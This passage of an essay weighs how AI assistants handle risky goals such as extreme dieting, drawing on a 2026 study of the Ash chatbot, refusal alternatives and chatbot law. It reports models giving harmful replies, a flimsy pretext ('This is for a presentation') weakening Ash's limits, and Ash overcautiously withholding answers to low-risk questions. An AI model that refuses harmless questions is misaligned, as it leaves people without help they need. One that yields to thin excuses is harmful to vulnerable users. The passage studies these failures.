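Only 180 of the 670 flagged users, or 27%, have an eating disorder. The detector wrongly flags just 5% of the people without one, but there are so many of them that the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones.

Let *b* be the average benefit of a response to a flagged person with an eating disorder and *c* its average harm to a flagged person without one. The response does more good than harm if 180*b* is greater than 490*c*, which means *b* must be more than about 2.7 times *c*. A question meets this threshold much more easily than a refusal. Asking "How did you choose that target?" takes most people a few seconds to answer. A refusal could deprive someone of help they need before an operation, and its benefit to a person with an eating disorder is uncertain, because they can take the target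 to another app.

The answers also help the assistant decide what to do next. Suppose 80% of the flagged people with an eating disorder give a worrying answer, compared with 10% of the other flagged people. Then 144 people with a disorder and 49 without would give worrying answers. About 75% of that group has a disorder, so the assistant has a much better reason to be firm with them. But 36 people with a disorder gave reassuring answers and the detector missed another 20, so screening would leave 56 of the 200 unprotected, while a fixed limit on dangerous targets would still cover them.

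The 80% who answer honestly will soon stop doing so if an honest answer ends the conversation. OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to help with something illicit. That rule doesn't cover dieting, but a user with an eating disorder can learn the acceptable answer as quickly as someone seeking illicit help. An assistant that asks about a weight goal should therefore use the answer mainly to work out what help to offer.

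The proportion of correct flags also depends on who uses the product. If 20% of the 10,000 users had an eating disorder, the same detector would flag 1,800 people correctly and 400 incorrectly, so 82% of its flags would be correct. A company could therefore justify a firmer response in an app for people recovering from eating disorders than in a general assistant, even if both used the same detector.

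### A test on 20,000 real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) evaluated Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, using scripted tests and real conversations. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

The study's harmful-response rates come from 30 scripted prompts, not from the conversations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had written the prompts, ten for each of three topics. The researchers sent each prompt 100 times to Ash and to three OpenAI models, and used a judge model to classify each reply as harmful or not.

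| Harmful replies | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.4% | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 8.4% | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance use | 9.9% | 31% | 54% | 45% |

Ash did much better on all three topics. But the researchers sent each prompt 100 times, which shows how consistently a model answers ten questions, not how it would handle the many other ways people ask. They also tested OpenAI's models without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, though they removed Ash's too, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Even a flimsy excuse weakened Ash's limits. When the researchers added "This is for a presentation", its harmful replies rose to 10% on self-harm and 18% on eating disorders.

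A chatbot can also avoid harmful replies by saying very little. In another test, the researchers asked 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated for risk. Ash answered very-low-risk questions directly about 5% of the time, while the OpenAI models always answered them directly. Ash answered medium-risk questions directly 18% of the time, so its caution didn't simply increase with risk. A worried parent or a student with a harmless question would probably have found Ash frustrating.

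For the second part of the study, the researchers sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share them. They looked only for suicidal thoughts and self-injury, so this part provides no evidence about eating disorders or substance use. Ash's chatbot can suggest crisis services itself, and a separate classifier can show a banner that does the same. A judge model looked for conversations that the classifier had missed, and clinicians reviewed those.

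| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed to flag a conversation | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Neither layer offered crisis services | 3 | 0 |

Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations that the classifier had missed, and the chatbot had offered crisis services in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury, not suicidal thoughts. Stamatis and colleagues divide those three by all 800 flagged conversations to get a failure rate of 0.38%. They call this a lower bound because clinicians didn't review conversations that the judge hadn't flagged. The absence of failures in December is also less reassuring because the stricter rule sent fewer borderline cases to the clinicians.

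The classifier on its own did less well. Even if all 456 conversations it caught were real cases, it missed 80 of 536, or about 15%. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm. The classifier missed later messages written only in the code, but the chatbot recognised it and offered crisis services. This is good evidence for having a second layer that can follow the conversation.

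The review also found many false alarms. Clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 84% of the September conversations they read and 49% of the December ones. These were cases where the judge and the classifier disagreed, so they were probably harder than average. The study doesn't report how often the classifier showed a banner to someone who didn't need it, and a company would need to know that before using its flags to trigger anything stronger.

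### Between compliance and refusal

Suppose Sam tells an assistant that he wants to lose 10 kilos in the six weeks before his sister's wedding. The assistant has better options than giving him a starvation diet or refusing to discuss it.

| Response | What the assistant could do for Sam | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Ask how he chose the number | Feels like an interrogation if repeated |
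| Stating a concern | Explain why losing weight that fast is risky | Becomes a lecture if he already knows |
| Serving a safer aim | Plan slower weight loss, or help him find a suit that fits now | Still harmful if he is already underweight |
| Harm reduction | If he insists on a crash diet, tell him which symptoms mean he should stop and get help | Can look like approval |
| Referral | Help him write to his doctor | Leaves him alone while he waits |

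Asking and stating a concern are barely paternalistic, because Sam can still do what he likes. Mill supported people offering each other advice, even when it was unwelcome. Offering a safer version of the aim requires more care. OpenAI suggests telling the user who wants to starve herself that starvation isn't healthy, then offering "alternative ways to get to what you want". That could help if she wants to feel less miserable about her body. But if she wants to be thinner and is already underweight, it would still be wrong to offer her a gentler diet.

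*Harm reduction* means making a risky activity less dangerous without requiring the person to stop. Drug services do this when they give clean needles to people who inject. Similarly, if a user is determined to take a pill at a festival, an assistant could warn them not to mix it with alcohol and tell their friends how to recognise an overdose. If it refuses to discuss the pill, the user may take it without this information.

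OpenAI's 2025 rules leave limited room for harm reduction. Once a user has indicated an illicit intention, the model should refuse guidance, even if it would have given the same information in another context, though it may explain the possible consequences. A warning about mixing drugs could count as guidance or as an explanation of consequences. The rule against enabling self-harm is stricter, with good reason, because advice on a safer method can still help someone injure themselves. The case for harm reduction is strongest when the person will probably go ahead anyway and the advice lowers the danger without making the activity easier.

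An assistant can use a referral to end a difficult conversation. Stamatis and colleagues cite median waits of 43 to 67 days for outpatient psychiatric care in the United States, so the user may need other support for weeks. One of the three failures in their study shows the limits of grading an assistant on whether it makes a referral. A user who wanted to cut themselves talked to Ash and wrote afterwards that the urge had gone. The researchers counted this as a failure because Ash hadn't mentioned crisis services, although it had done so a week earlier. A rubric should reward referrals and also give credit for conversations that help.

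### Whose values the limits express

Developers who decide what is too dangerous for users will rely partly on their own values and interests. Kirk and colleagues include profit among the motives that could shape a company's limits. Prejudice and ignorance can shape them too. For example, if nobody on the team has fasted for Ramadan, they may write a rule that treats a month of daytime fasting as a symptom of illness.

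Transparency makes such mistakes easier to find. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and the 2025 version tells the model not to apply higher-level instructions quietly in a way that misleads the user, unless those instructions are marked as confidential. That exception is large, because a company could mark its most contentious limits as confidential. A reasonable compromise is to publish each limit and its reason but withhold the exact signals a detector uses.

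Publishing the limits doesn't give anyone outside the company a say in them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to disagreements. This is better than relying on employees alone, but OpenAI still chose which changes to make, and a survey of that size may include almost no one affected by a rule about supervised diets, for example.

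An appeal lets an affected person explain why the rule is wrong for them. A patient could show a reviewer a letter from her dietitian. But with 10 million users, the detector described above would produce 490,000 false flags. If one in ten of the people wrongly flagged appealed, reviewers would have 49,000 cases to read. Human review therefore makes more sense for lasting restrictions than for a single cautious reply, which the user can usually deal with by correcting the assistant.

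The simplest remedy is an override, which Anderson and colleagues make central to their opt-in mode. It works well for questions, warnings and delays that the user never asked for, but if every limit had one, Nora could switch off the limit that protects her. A developer should keep the list of limits without an override short, and include only those where fulfilling the request would itself cause serious injury and the limit places little burden on other users. For example, refusing to set an underweight target for someone who isn't under medical care would qualify, but not refusing to discuss dieting with anyone the detector has flagged.

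OpenAI also answers the charge of overreach by arguing that developers who impose overly restrictive rules will lose customers in an open market. That is probably true, and it may restrain companies that lecture their users. But the same competition also rewards an app that accepts Nora's target when every other app has refused it.

### What the law requires

Laws can set minimum standards that competition doesn't erode. The United States has no federal law governing AI systems, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), so most of the relevant duties come from states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures this year.

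*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve states' laws on *companion chatbots*, which hold ongoing conversations with users and usually have humanlike features. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, have a procedure for crises, protect minors, and not misrepresent the chatbot as a licensed professional, though the details differ between states.

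In *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a guide published by an app company, Moen (2026) lists six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots: Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont.

General assistants may be exempt from some of these duties. NPR found that technology companies had heavily influenced many state bills, and that some laws enacted in 2026 exempt most popular chatbots. Even where the laws apply, the common duties that Tobey and colleagues describe include no rule for handling a competent adult's harmful goal. Nora's target mostly remains in Kirk and colleagues' second tier, where the company decides.

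The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect by banning AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025. An assistant that learned to encourage relapses in users like Pedro might fall under it, but a violation would be harder to prove if the assistant merely followed Nora's instructions.

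The newest American laws focus on children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's governor signed bills in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions. *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that California will require developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

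On 28 October, New York's governor signed a stricter law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18, including flattery and messages that encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. The state attorney general can sue developers who break it, and the penalties can include shutting the chatbot down. Once the law takes effect, companies will no longer decide for themselves whether these chatbots may encourage unhealthy behaviour in minors.

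Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which could make it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. Developers will have to decide, for example, whether a companion chatbot may tell a 15-year-old that she has done brilliantly after she keeps to her own revision plan for a week.
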